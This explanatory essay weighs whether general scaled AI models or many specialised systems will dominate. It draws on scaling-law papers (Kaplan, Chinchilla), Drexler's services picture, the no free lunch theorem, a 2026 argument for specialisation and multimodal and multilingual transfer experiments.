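# Specialised AI systems and general scaled models: can both predictions hold in the long run?

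## The two predictions and when they conflict

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems vary widely in how many kinds of task they can do. A chess engine only plays chess, while a general model, such as GPT-6 or Gemini 4, is a single trained program that writes text and computer code, answers questions and does many other unrelated tasks. Some researchers predict that advanced AI will be a large collection of specialised systems, each built for one kind of work. Others predict that general models, trained on ever more data with ever more computing power, will take over the tasks of specialised systems.

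Both predictions took their present form in 2019 and 2020. They came from different questions, so saying where they conflict is harder than it looks.

### The scaling prediction

Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. During a single research project, the available computation looks fixed, so researchers gain most by adding what they know about the problem. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton's examples are the search program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the Go programs that followed 20 years later, speech recognition and computer vision. Search and learning seemed to Sutton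 to be two methods that could make use of unlimited computation.

"The Bitter Lesson" is about general methods, not general models. One of Sutton's examples, the program that beat Kasparov, could only play chess and ran on special hardware. If engineers applied one learning method separately to a thousand tasks, they would get a thousand specialists, and Sutton's lesson would still hold. The case for general models needed other evidence, most of which came from language models.

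A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to reduce the network's errors. A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Researchers score it by its loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

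Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss depends on size. They trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed a power law:

L = (K / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and K a constant. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts it by about 5%. By this formula, halving the loss through size alone would take a model about 9,000 times larger. Similar laws held for data (exponent 0.095) and for computing power (0.050), as long as no other shortage limited the model.

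The gains per step were small but continued across the whole range, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten eventually. They also tested a modest form of transfer, which is how training on one task affects performance on another. Their models had a somewhat higher loss on text from other sources, such as books and Wikipedia, but it fell in parallel with the loss on the text they had trained on.

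Later work revised these exponents. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making models too large for their data. Kaplan's team had found that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Hoffmann's team put the exponent at about 0.50, which means that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times as much data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to the way Kaplan's team counted parameters, combined with the small scale of its experiments.

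The Chinchilla formula also has a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the floor, the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor because text is partly unpredictable. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, most of which is the floor. Ten times the parameters on the same data would lower the loss by only about 2%. The exponent 0.34 describes only one part of the loss above the floor, so comparing it with Kaplan's 0.076 does not show that scaling had become four times as effective. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) showed in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Most recently, Liu and Gore (2026) proposed in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents are about one third for model size, one third for data and one sixth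 for computing power, whatever the details of the data. With an exponent of one sixth, ten times the computing power removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

Narrow models follow scaling laws too, so none of this shows that a general model beats a specialist. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on computer code alone and found nearly the same balance between model size and data. Barkeshli and colleagues found power laws in small networks trained only to predict random walks on a graph, which is a very narrow task. More data and computing power also help specialists, wherever enough data of the right kind exists.

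The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks keep gaining broad abilities as they grow larger and are trained on more data with more computing power. The essayist Gwern (2020) argued for it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, just after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times the size of its predecessor. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict the next token of internet text, yet after reading a few examples it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams, with no further training.

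Gwern's explanation is based on how a model's loss falls during training. A model first learns the frequencies of letters, then words, then grammar. After that, its remaining errors are ones that take knowledge or reasoning to fix, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. These errors add little to the average loss. Gwern estimates that guessing "he" or "she" at random, rather than always choosing correctly, raises the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. So a tiny fall in loss can reflect a large gain in competence, and a model that predicted text as well as people do would have had to learn much of what people know. Gwern admitted to having found this argument unconvincing on its own, since the necessary training might have required more text than exists, but GPT-3 provided the evidence that the approach worked at an affordable scale.

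Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern expected a single model to handle robotics, coding, games and office work. The essay also predicted that parameter counts would stop growing for a while after Chinchilla, and doubted that running exactly the same weights over both raw video and source code could be useful. So even a leading advocate of scale expected some division of labour inside the general model.

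### The AI services picture

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) made the rival forecast. He expected advanced AI to consist of many bounded services that could together do any task, including developing new services. Drexler pictured the space of all tasks as a floor and the services as tiles of different sizes, with broad services coordinating narrower ones. His main reason is that bodies of knowledge such as organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so separate systems can learn them in parallel and merging them gains little. Limits on time, information and resources also rule out universal competence in one system, however good its learning method. But Drexler defined a service by what it does and left open how engineers build it. A translation service might draw on very broad knowledge of the world, and the definition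 allows one model to provide several services.

### Three levels of specialisation

Whether the two predictions conflict therefore depends on which part of a system is specialised. For example, a law firm that wants an assistant to read commercial leases and flag unusual clauses could get one in several ways.

The firm could train a network from scratch on leases and lawyers' notes about them, which would be specialisation in **separately trained weights**. The weights would start as random numbers and end up holding only what the network learned from the leases and notes.

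The firm could instead start from a general model and change it, which gives an **adapted general model**. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on narrower data, here a few thousand annotated leases. Often they freeze the original weights and train only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. A model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many uses in this way is called a foundation model.

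The firm could also build a **specialised system around a general model** without changing the model's weights, so other people could still use the same model for unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday. The model would receive everything specific to leases as context, meaning the instructions, documents and history available to it at the time of use. The firm would write instructions on what counts as unusual. It would add retrieval, a search that finds similar clauses in the firm's archive and adds them to the context along with the lease. It might also add routing, which sends each request to the component judged best for it, so that a two-page parking licence goes to a cheaper model than a shopping-centre lease.

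Some techniques are hard to classify under this scheme. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. For example, the firm could have a large general model annotate 100,000 leases and then train a small model on the annotations. If the small model starts from random weights, it inherits none of the general model's weights, but everything it has learned about those leases came from that model. A mixture of experts is a single network in which a learned router chooses which blocks of weights process each piece of text. This is specialisation within a model that remains general as a whole.

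*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as the trained parameters plus the architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning the lease assistant changes the model, while giving it an archive to search changes only the system.

A legal experiment by Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, shows how much each level can contribute and how hard the levels can be to tell apart. The task was to read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and pick the right charge out of 191. They started from gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download, and had another AI model repeatedly rewrite the software around it. This raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% without changing the weights. When they also trained an adapter, accuracy reached 70.1%,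 compared with a previous best of 45.0%.

This result does not quite separate the effect of the surrounding system from that of the adaptation. The software that reached 50.0% was built around a small conventional text classifier, which is itself a separately trained narrow model. The adapter then made the general model better at writing such classifiers. Hebbar and colleagues report that they also ran the trial programs on the test cases during training, which would inflate the final figure. Advocates of either prediction could cite the result as support, because a general model designed the system and a specialist model classified the cases.

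### Strong and weak forms

Each prediction has a strong and a weak form. Strong scaling is the claim that for every task the best system is a general model. Weak scaling requires only that the best systems are built on general models, so it allows fine-tuning and specialised surroundings. Strong specialisation is the claim that separately trained narrow models do most of the work. Weak specialisation requires only that most of the work is done by systems that differ by task, at whatever level. (Gwern uses "weak scaling hypothesis" for something else, the view that researchers must invent the parts of a general intelligence one at a time and can then scale each of them.)

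| | Strong specialisation: separately trained narrow models do most work | Weak specialisation: systems that differ by task do most work |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong scaling:** for every task the best system is a general model | Contradictory, if most work goes to the best system | Compatible, if the systems differ only in what surrounds the model |
| **Weak scaling:** the best systems are built on general models | Contradictory, if most work goes to the best system | Compatible |

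In the bottom right cell, a law firm's lease assistant and a hospital's note-taker run on the same general model, each with its own instructions, archive and perhaps adapter. Both schools could claim this outcome as a success, but the weak forms of their predictions rule out little. If different instructions are enough to make two systems "differ by task", weak specialisation would be hard to refute.

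The result in the top right cell depends on the level. If the lease assistant is an unchanged general model with a good archive, strong scaling holds. If fine-tuning on leases makes it better than any unadapted model could be, strong scaling fails for that task but weak scaling holds. Distillation is the doubtful case in the bottom left cell. If most work goes to small models trained on the outputs of large ones, the two sides would have to agree on whether such models are "built on" general models before they could say who was right.

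Strong scaling is also the easiest of the four claims to refute, because it covers every task and one lasting exception is enough. For the same reason, average results cannot establish it. When Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with Jurassic-1, a general model more than twice its size, Chinchilla predicted text better in 14 of 16 categories but worse in mathematics problems and technical chat logs. Strong specialisation is a claim about quantities, so it has to specify a unit. A million automatic checks of lease dates may count for more than one legal opinion when measured by requests, but for far less when measured by money.

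### "Best", "most used" and "the long run"

The condition in the left-hand column, that most work goes to the best system, often doesn't hold. The scaling claims are about which system is best at a task, while the specialisation claims are about which systems people use most. A firm that needs to extract the expiry dates from a million pages of leases may well choose a small model that makes slightly more mistakes but costs a hundredth as much, and keep the general model for the difficult clauses. General models could then be best at everything while specialised ones handled most of the work, and all four claims could be true at once.

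How long such a situation could last depends on what "the long run" means. If it means a state in which resources are so abundant that people no longer need to save money, time or energy, nobody would have a reason to settle for less than the best system. Except on tasks so easy that several systems do them perfectly, the best system would then also be the most used, and the contradictions in the left-hand column would hold in full. If "the long run" means only a distant future in which people still need to save these resources, the best system and the most used one can differ indefinitely.

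Sutton argues from the falling price of computation, which points towards abundance, while Drexler argues from limits to resources, which assumes that cost still matters. Whether cost still matters depends on how much computation people use as well as on its price. Suppose a general model reads a page for one cent and a specialist does it for a hundredth of a cent. The specialist saves $9,900 on a million pages, which might pay for building it. If both prices fall a thousandfold, the specialist is still a hundred times cheaper, but it saves only $9.90, and no one would build it for that. If the lower prices lead people to have a thousand times as many pages read, the saving is $9,900 again.

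## The 2026 argument that AI must specialise

Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many bounded services, partly because time, information and resources are limited. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue from similar limits that the best AI systems will be specialists. One of the four authors is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner.

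Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for the goal of AI research. Definitions vary, but many describe a machine that can do whatever a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues object that humans are specialists too. Evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, is weak compared with chess programs. Humans are still very useful, so AI can be useful without being general.

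This does not show that specialised AI would be better than general AI. To support that claim, the paper relies on the no free lunch theorem, the limits of finite resources, interference between tasks, an analogy with ecology and markets, and the success of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes.

### What the no free lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert proved it in 1996 for supervised learning, in which an algorithm sees correctly labelled examples and then predicts the labels of new ones. His result depends on averaging over every possible way of labelling the examples, with each given the same weight. On that average, all algorithms do equally well on examples they have not seen. If there are two possible labels, they all score 50%.

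For example, suppose an algorithm trained on a thousand emails labelled as spam or not spam must label three more. The theorem assumes that all eight possible labellings are equally likely, whatever the first thousand emails looked like. Any prediction therefore gets all three labels right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. The average is 1.5 correct labels, the same as from tossing a coin for each email.

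A specialised spam filter would also score 50% here, so the theorem gives specialists no advantage over general learners. To prefer any algorithm, one has to assume something about which problems actually occur. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, expresses this with a formula, which in simplified form is:

expected performance = sum over all problems f of P(f) × (performance on f)

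P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. It depends only on the world, and the other factor depends only on the algorithm. An algorithm does well if it is "aligned" with P(f), meaning it performs well on the likely problems. Wolpert stresses that the theorem is not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that an algorithm succeeds by fitting its target problem, but the target may be broad. If the likely problems have a lot in common, one algorithm can fit many of them.

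Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real problems have a lot in common. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Data with regular patterns have short programs, but most possible data have no patterns. At most one dataset in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the data themselves, and this limit halves with each further bit. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

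Real data turned out to be very different. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and for most datasets the compressed labels were much smaller than the raw ones. They also converted tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into small images, one per row with one pixel per column, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network predicted the labels well, although the tables had no spatial structure for it to use. GPT-3 gave far higher probability to number sequences with short formulas than to complicated ones, and even language models with random weights tended to produce simple, repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simplicity, and that the no free lunch theorems "should play no part" in deciding how much to tailor a model to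 its problem.

Wolpert had warned that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. For example, researchers often choose between algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. Over all possible problems, choosing the algorithm with the worst result would work just as often as choosing the one with the best. But Goldblum and colleagues go beyond non-uniformity by giving evidence that real data and networks are biased in the same direction. Relying on that evidence still requires an assumption about the world, but specialists also need such an assumption to learn from their own data.

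None of this proves that general models win. Goldblum and colleagues trained their image network separately on each table, so their results show that one learning method can serve many tasks, as Sutton's lesson would suggest, but not that one set of weights can. The no free lunch theorem is also about learning methods. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) draws a related distinction between a generic algorithm and the assumptions a user supplies for each application. A general model and a specialist can come from the same algorithm trained on different data, in which case the theorem has no bearing on which is better.

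### Finite resources and interference between tasks

The argument from finite resources does not depend on the theorem. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that a system with a fixed amount of energy does better by using it on a limited set of tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, because each task's share would then approach zero. This is a good argument against a machine that excels at every computable task, but the developers of general models want them to do a large, finite number of tasks, many of which overlap. A model that learns English grammar once can use it to read both leases and medical notes.

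How much a general model saves in this way depends on transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. They worry about negative transfer, which can happen when tasks compete for the same weights. If training on medical notes pushes a weight up and training on leases pushes it down, the model ends up with a compromise that may suit neither. It takes experiments to find out how often this happens in practice and whether it affects larger models less.

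Goldfeder and colleagues see mixtures of experts as developers admitting that sharing every weight across all tasks has limits. That may be right, but a mixture of experts is still a general model. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow for specialisation inside a general model in their main prediction. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to be worse at proteins than a protein specialist, unless it "internally recovers specialization". If a general model did match the specialist, they could say it must have specialised internally. This exception makes the prediction very hard to refute and removes its conflict with strong scaling, which allows any structure inside a general model.

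The 2026 argument also draws on the theory of computation. In the worst case, finding a plan that reaches a goal takes an impractical amount of computing, even in simple formal worlds. An agent that only has to handle a restricted set of environments can use their structure to avoid the worst cases. But a general agent can also use that structure when it meets one of those environments, without first being able to solve the hardest planning problems.

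### Ecology, markets and AlphaFold

Specialisation is common in nature, and Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this to trade-offs. An organism that becomes better suited to one niche often becomes worse suited to others, so natural selection tends to favour specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to affect AI similarly, with users abandoning models that cost too much or perform too poorly on the tasks that matter.

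In biologists' own models, whether specialists do better depends on the conditions. The ecologist Richard Levins asked why every species is not a generalist, given that environments vary so much. According to *The problem of mediocre generalists*, the answer in his models depended on how the environment varied and on the shape of the trade-off. *Species matter for predicting the functioning of evolving microbial communities* simulates microbes that live on several foods. In the basic version, a microbe that divided its effort equally between two enzymes grew half as fast on each food as a specialist did. Adding a further penalty for maintaining several enzymes favoured specialists more, and populations that started out specialised stayed that way.

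Negative transfer would be the equivalent of that extra burden in a neural network. Positive transfer would be the opposite, as if the enzyme for one food also helped to digest the other. So the analogy favours specialists only if we already know that tasks interfere with each other more than they help. The analogy also leaves out how cheaply software can be copied. A developer can train a general model once and run it in thousands of places, spreading the cost of training over many uses.

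Market competition removes systems that perform badly, whether they are specialised or general. *Economy of Minds* (2026) tested which kind survives in a simulated market where AI agents bid for the right to work on finance questions. One agent had all four available tools, for searching company filings, searching the web, reading web pages and retrieving information. It competed with more specialised agents, which continued to win many of the auctions. The researchers attribute this to the generalist's limited instructions, which had to cover everything from the format of each tool to checking accounts, while a specialist's could concentrate on one part of the work. The result supports weak specialisation, since the agents differed in their instructions and tools, but it is not evidence that each task needs separately trained weights.

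AlphaFold has its own weights, and Goldfeder and colleagues treat it as the clearest example of what focusing on one task can achieve. It set a new standard for predicting protein structures. But a specialised system's record shows only that nobody had built a better general system by then. To find out how much the narrow focus contributed, researchers would have to train a comparable system on both proteins and other subjects, then compare the two.

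AlphaFold also matters to the authors' claim that their position is consistent with Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". They distinguish knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. They argue that as computing power grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their structure, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. The distinction is sound, since Sutton's lesson holds for specialists too. But the lesson does not show that working only on proteins helps, and neither does AlphaFold on its own. By the authors' account, its designers used both task-specific training and a task-specific architecture, so its success combines narrow focus with the kind of human knowledge that Sutton expects to lose its value.

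### Hassabis's reply

The argument about human intelligence had already caused a public dispute. In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the reply at length. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it learns from. By generality he meant that a system's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general in this sense, and he described brains and foundation models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it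 remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that humans are neither universal nor general. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, as the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems. People feel general because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do.

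Both sides therefore agree that finite systems have to specialise somewhat, and much of their remaining disagreement is about the word "general". Hassabis's definition describes what a system could learn with unlimited resources, so it does not settle how a general system compares with a specialist on the same budget. The reply to Hassabis counts all possible problems equally, as the no free lunch theorem does. Almost all of those problems are noise that nobody wants to learn, so failing at them matters little. The two predictions depend on the much smaller set of tasks people want done.

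Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which is closer to a general model than their title suggests. They define it as the ability to adapt and so exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They think such adaptation requires generic knowledge, which a system could learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, although they doubt that any single model or architecture will be enough. A developer who trained one model on broad data and then quickly adapted it to each task would achieve their goal and also confirm weak scaling.

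### A theorem in favour of general models

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved a result that favours general models. It concerns a world with finitely many possible states, where the state determines how likely each next token is in any given text. A model may represent two states differently or merge them, treating them as the same. A model trained only on leases can safely merge "the patient has measles" with "the patient has flu", because no lease depends on the difference. A model also trained on medical notes would make worse predictions if it merged them.

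Dalla Riva showed that the lowest loss a model can reach with a given representation is the sum of two parts:

lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess loss from merging

The excess loss is zero exactly when the model merges only states that its training texts do not distinguish. The "generalist advantage" theorem applies this to an equal mixture of several tasks. The excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the tasks, and none of these can be negative. So if a general model has zero excess loss on the mixture, it has zero excess loss on every task, and no specialist can beat it on any of them. A perfect specialist would tie with the general model on its own task, but would do worse on any other task that depends on a distinction it has dropped.

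A model can reach zero excess only if it can store every distinction that matters to any of the tasks. Dalla Riva proves that below a certain complexity, which depends on the tasks, every representation has some excess loss. The theorem therefore assumes that the model has enough capacity for all these distinctions, while Goldfeder and colleagues argue from the fact that capacity is scarce. The theorem also describes the best possible predictions from a representation, without proving that ordinary training would find them. Even a general model with a low average excess might do much worse than a specialist on one task. An average of 0.01 over ten tasks, for example, could mean zero on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth.

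Another of Dalla Riva's results suggests which tasks would suffer. Suppose a model has to pay a price for complexity. It then gains from keeping two groups of states apart only if:

predictive gain > β × h

The predictive gain is the average improvement in the model's predictions, β sets how heavily complexity is penalised, and h measures how much complexity the distinction adds. A distinction might improve predictions by 0.05 bits per token in medical notes and be useless elsewhere. If the right-hand side is 0.01 bits, a medical specialist would keep the distinction, but a general model trained on an equal mixture of medical notes and nine other tasks would drop it, because the average gain would be only 0.005 bits. Dalla Riva does not claim that real training follows this rule exactly. But if it does something similar, general models should be weakest on knowledge that matters in only a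 few of their tasks, until they are large enough for the complexity penalty to be small.

### Equal size or equal budget

The theorem assumes unlimited capacity, and the argument about infinitely many tasks leaves out what tasks have in common. An example with invented numbers illustrates a case between these extremes. Suppose ten tasks share 80% of what a model has to learn. A general model with N weights uses 0.8N for the shared part and divides the remaining 0.2N equally, so each task has 0.02N of its own and can draw on 0.82N in total. Suppose also that loss is proportional to size to the power −0.076, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured, and that cost is proportional to the number of weights.

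| System | Weights available to each task | Total weights for ten tasks | Loss compared with a full-size specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full-size specialists | N | 10N | 1 |
| One general model | 0.82N | N | 0.82^−0.076 ≈ 1.015 |
| Ten small specialists | 0.1N | N | 0.1^−0.076 ≈ 1.19 |

A specialist as large as the general model has about 1.5% lower loss, but ten such specialists have ten times as many weights in total. If ten specialists together have only as many weights as the general model, each has N/10 weights, and its loss is about 19% higher than a full-size specialist's and about 17% higher than the general model's. Whether specialists win therefore depends on whether the comparison holds equal the size of each model or the total number of weights.

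The size of these gaps depends on the assumptions. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.34 for one part of the loss above the floor. With that exponent, this part would be about 7% higher for the general model than for a full-size specialist, and 119% higher for the small specialists than for a full-size one. The order stays the same, and would do so even with less overlap between tasks. If the tasks shared nothing, the general model could reserve a tenth of its weights for each and tie with the small specialists. It could do worse than them only through negative transfer, which the example leaves out.

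In their argument from finite energy, Goldfeder and colleagues give the specialist the whole budget for its one task. That is the right comparison for a hospital that needs only one task and can only run models up to a certain size. But a company that wants to offer all ten tasks has to divide its budget among the specialists, and the limit on energy then favours the general model.

Training data can be scarce in the same way. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses when developers can safely divide a fixed number of trials among specialist programs that learn by trial and error. Each specialist needs a minimum number of trials to come close to its best performance. If ten specialists each need a million, a developer who divides the trials equally needs ten million to be sure of keeping the benefits of specialisation. With fewer, the specialists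 may learn too little to benefit from their narrower focus.

*Accordion* (2026) reports both kinds of comparison for language models that can vary their computation per token. The researchers trained one shared model to work at several levels of computation, and a separate specialist for each of three levels. When every model had trained on 80 billion tokens, the shared model's loss was within 0.003 nats (a unit of loss) of each specialist's. The researchers then gave each specialist the same total training computation as the shared model. The specialist for the highest level used more computation per token, so it trained on fewer tokens, and the shared model's loss was 0.0068 nats lower. The specialists differed in computation per token, not in subject matter, so the experiment did not test whether subjects such as law and medicine interfere with each other.

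## Experiments that train one model on several kinds of task

To measure transfer, researchers train one model on several kinds of data and compare it with models that trained on only one kind.

### Speech and text

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 training experiments on seven kinds of data, including text, speech, images, computer code and descriptions of molecules. They turned all of it into tokens, so that a single language model could learn to predict any of it. The loss on each kind of data alone followed a formula like Chinchilla's. They then trained models on seven pairs, with half the tokens from each kind, and fitted this formula:

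L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A / N^α + B / (D₁ + D₂)^β

On the left is the joint model's average loss on the two kinds of data. N is its number of parameters, and D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of training tokens of each kind. The terms on the right are:

- ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)], the average loss of two specialists, each with N parameters and each trained on one kind of data
- C, the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, which is zero if they have nothing in common
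- A / N^α, the cost of competing for a limited number of weights, which falls as the model grows
- B / (D₁ + D₂)^β, the cost of competing during training, which falls as the amount of data grows

If C is larger than the sum of the two penalties, the joint model beats the specialists, which Aghajanyan and colleagues call synergy. If C is smaller, the two kinds of data compete. For speech and text, the formula predicted that the break-even model needing the least compute would have 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion training tokens. They had fitted the formula to models with at most 6.7 billion parameters, so this was an extrapolation. To test it, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens of speech and text, along with specialists of the same size. The joint model did better than the average of the specialists, as predicted.

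Each specialist had as many weights as the joint model, so the two together had twice as many. This kind of comparison favoured specialists in the equal-budget example above, which makes the joint model's win more impressive, but it was only one test of one pair, speech and text. Because the formula averages the two losses, a joint model could also win overall while being worse at one of them.

Part of the conclusion follows from the formula's form. Both penalties approach zero as models and datasets grow, so whenever C is above zero, a large enough joint model must outperform separate models. The experiments could only establish how large it needs to be. For speech and text, the predicted break-even model was not very large, since Gopher already had ten times as many parameters.

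*Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that mixing text into speech recordings made models learn speech faster. In *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter text model scored higher on text tests after further training on speech and text together. But that training covered 1.67 trillion tokens, so the model may have improved simply because it trained for longer.

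### Adding images

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, revised the 2023 formula after 268 training runs on text, images and audio. Their models were mixtures of experts with between 457 million and 8.3 billion parameters. Instead of a single C for each pair, they measured the effect in each direction, because images might harm audio more than audio harms images. Leaving out a correction for repeated data, the loss on one kind of data is:

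L = E + A / [N × e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [D × e^(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂)]^β

Here h is the share of the training data that is of this kind, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of the other two. If c is negative, the other data reduce the number of weights effectively available for this kind. If v₁ or v₂ is negative, the corresponding data make each token of this kind less useful. The fitted values were:

| Data the model is learning | Effect of text (v) | Effect of images (v) | Effect of audio (v) | Weights effectively available at a 10% share |
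|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | – | −0.558 | 0.146, unreliable | 66% |
| Images | −0.583 | – | 0.130, unreliable | 47% |
| Audio | −0.102 | −0.795 | – | 19% |

Most of the effects are negative, but their size depends heavily on the mixture of training data. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, the images cancel the benefit of about 51 billion of the text tokens, or 5%. When audio makes up a tenth of the training data, only about a fifth of the model's weights are available for it. So a general model loses little on its main subject but can lose a lot on minor ones.

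With negative values of c and v, this formula cannot produce synergy. As a joint model grows, sharing harms its performance less, and its loss approaches that of an equally large specialist but never falls below it. For very large models, the 2023 formula therefore predicts that the general model will win whenever C is positive, while the 2026 formula predicts a near tie for most combinations. The largest model that Khandelwal and colleagues tested had 12.6 billion parameters, which is probably too small to show which prediction is right.

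Text does not have a negative effect on every image task. When Khandelwal and colleagues fitted separate values for two of them, text helped the model describe images (+0.400) but made it worse at generating them (−0.716). They caution that their values depend on choices such as how they converted images into tokens.

With other choices, sharing one model between tasks reduced performance much less. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared joint models trained on text and images with single-purpose models at several computing budgets. LeCun, who co-wrote the argument that AI must specialise, is also a senior author on this paper. At the largest budget, an ordinary joint network reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only network. (Perplexity is another way to express loss, so lower is better.) It also scored 0.622 on an image-generation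 test, against 0.598 for an image-only network. With mixtures of experts, the joint model was slightly better than the specialist at images and slightly worse at text, with a perplexity of 12.3 against 12.0.

Specialisation inside the network contributed to these results. By default, Tong and colleagues gave text and images separate weights in part of each layer, which in one test lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13. When they used a mixture of experts without assigning any expert to text or images, the router sent mainly text to most experts and mainly images to others. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this kind of internal specialisation, which here developed within a single general model.

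Tong and colleagues also tested whether a model does better on a narrow task when it trains only on data for that task. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion tokens of either video, captioned images or plain text. After the same fine-tuning, all the mixed models answered questions about pictures more accurately than the specialist, which had trained on five times as much task data. Similarly, training on half navigation data and half ordinary video gave better predictions of what a robot will see as it moves than training on the same total amount of navigation data alone.

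These two results are better evidence for general training than a small difference in average loss, because the specialist's whole training budget went to its own task and it still performed worse. They support weak scaling, since the best model for answering questions about pictures was a broadly trained one that the researchers then adapted.

### What each added language costs

With languages, researchers can vary the number of things a model has to learn while the task, predicting text, stays the same. Beyond some point, adding languages to a model of fixed size makes it worse at the languages it already had, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured it as part of a study with 774 training experiments and models of up to 8 billion parameters. For a model trained equally on K languages, they found:

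L = E + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

D is the number of training tokens per language. The positive exponent on K means that a model needs more weights to handle more languages. The negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less data of its own as more are added, because training on the others helps.

To serve four times as many languages without a higher loss, a developer needs a model with 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total training data, which is 32% less data per language. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this general model takes 3.84 times the original computation. Four separate models of the original size, each trained on a quarter of the languages, would take four times the original computation, so the general model saves only about 4%.

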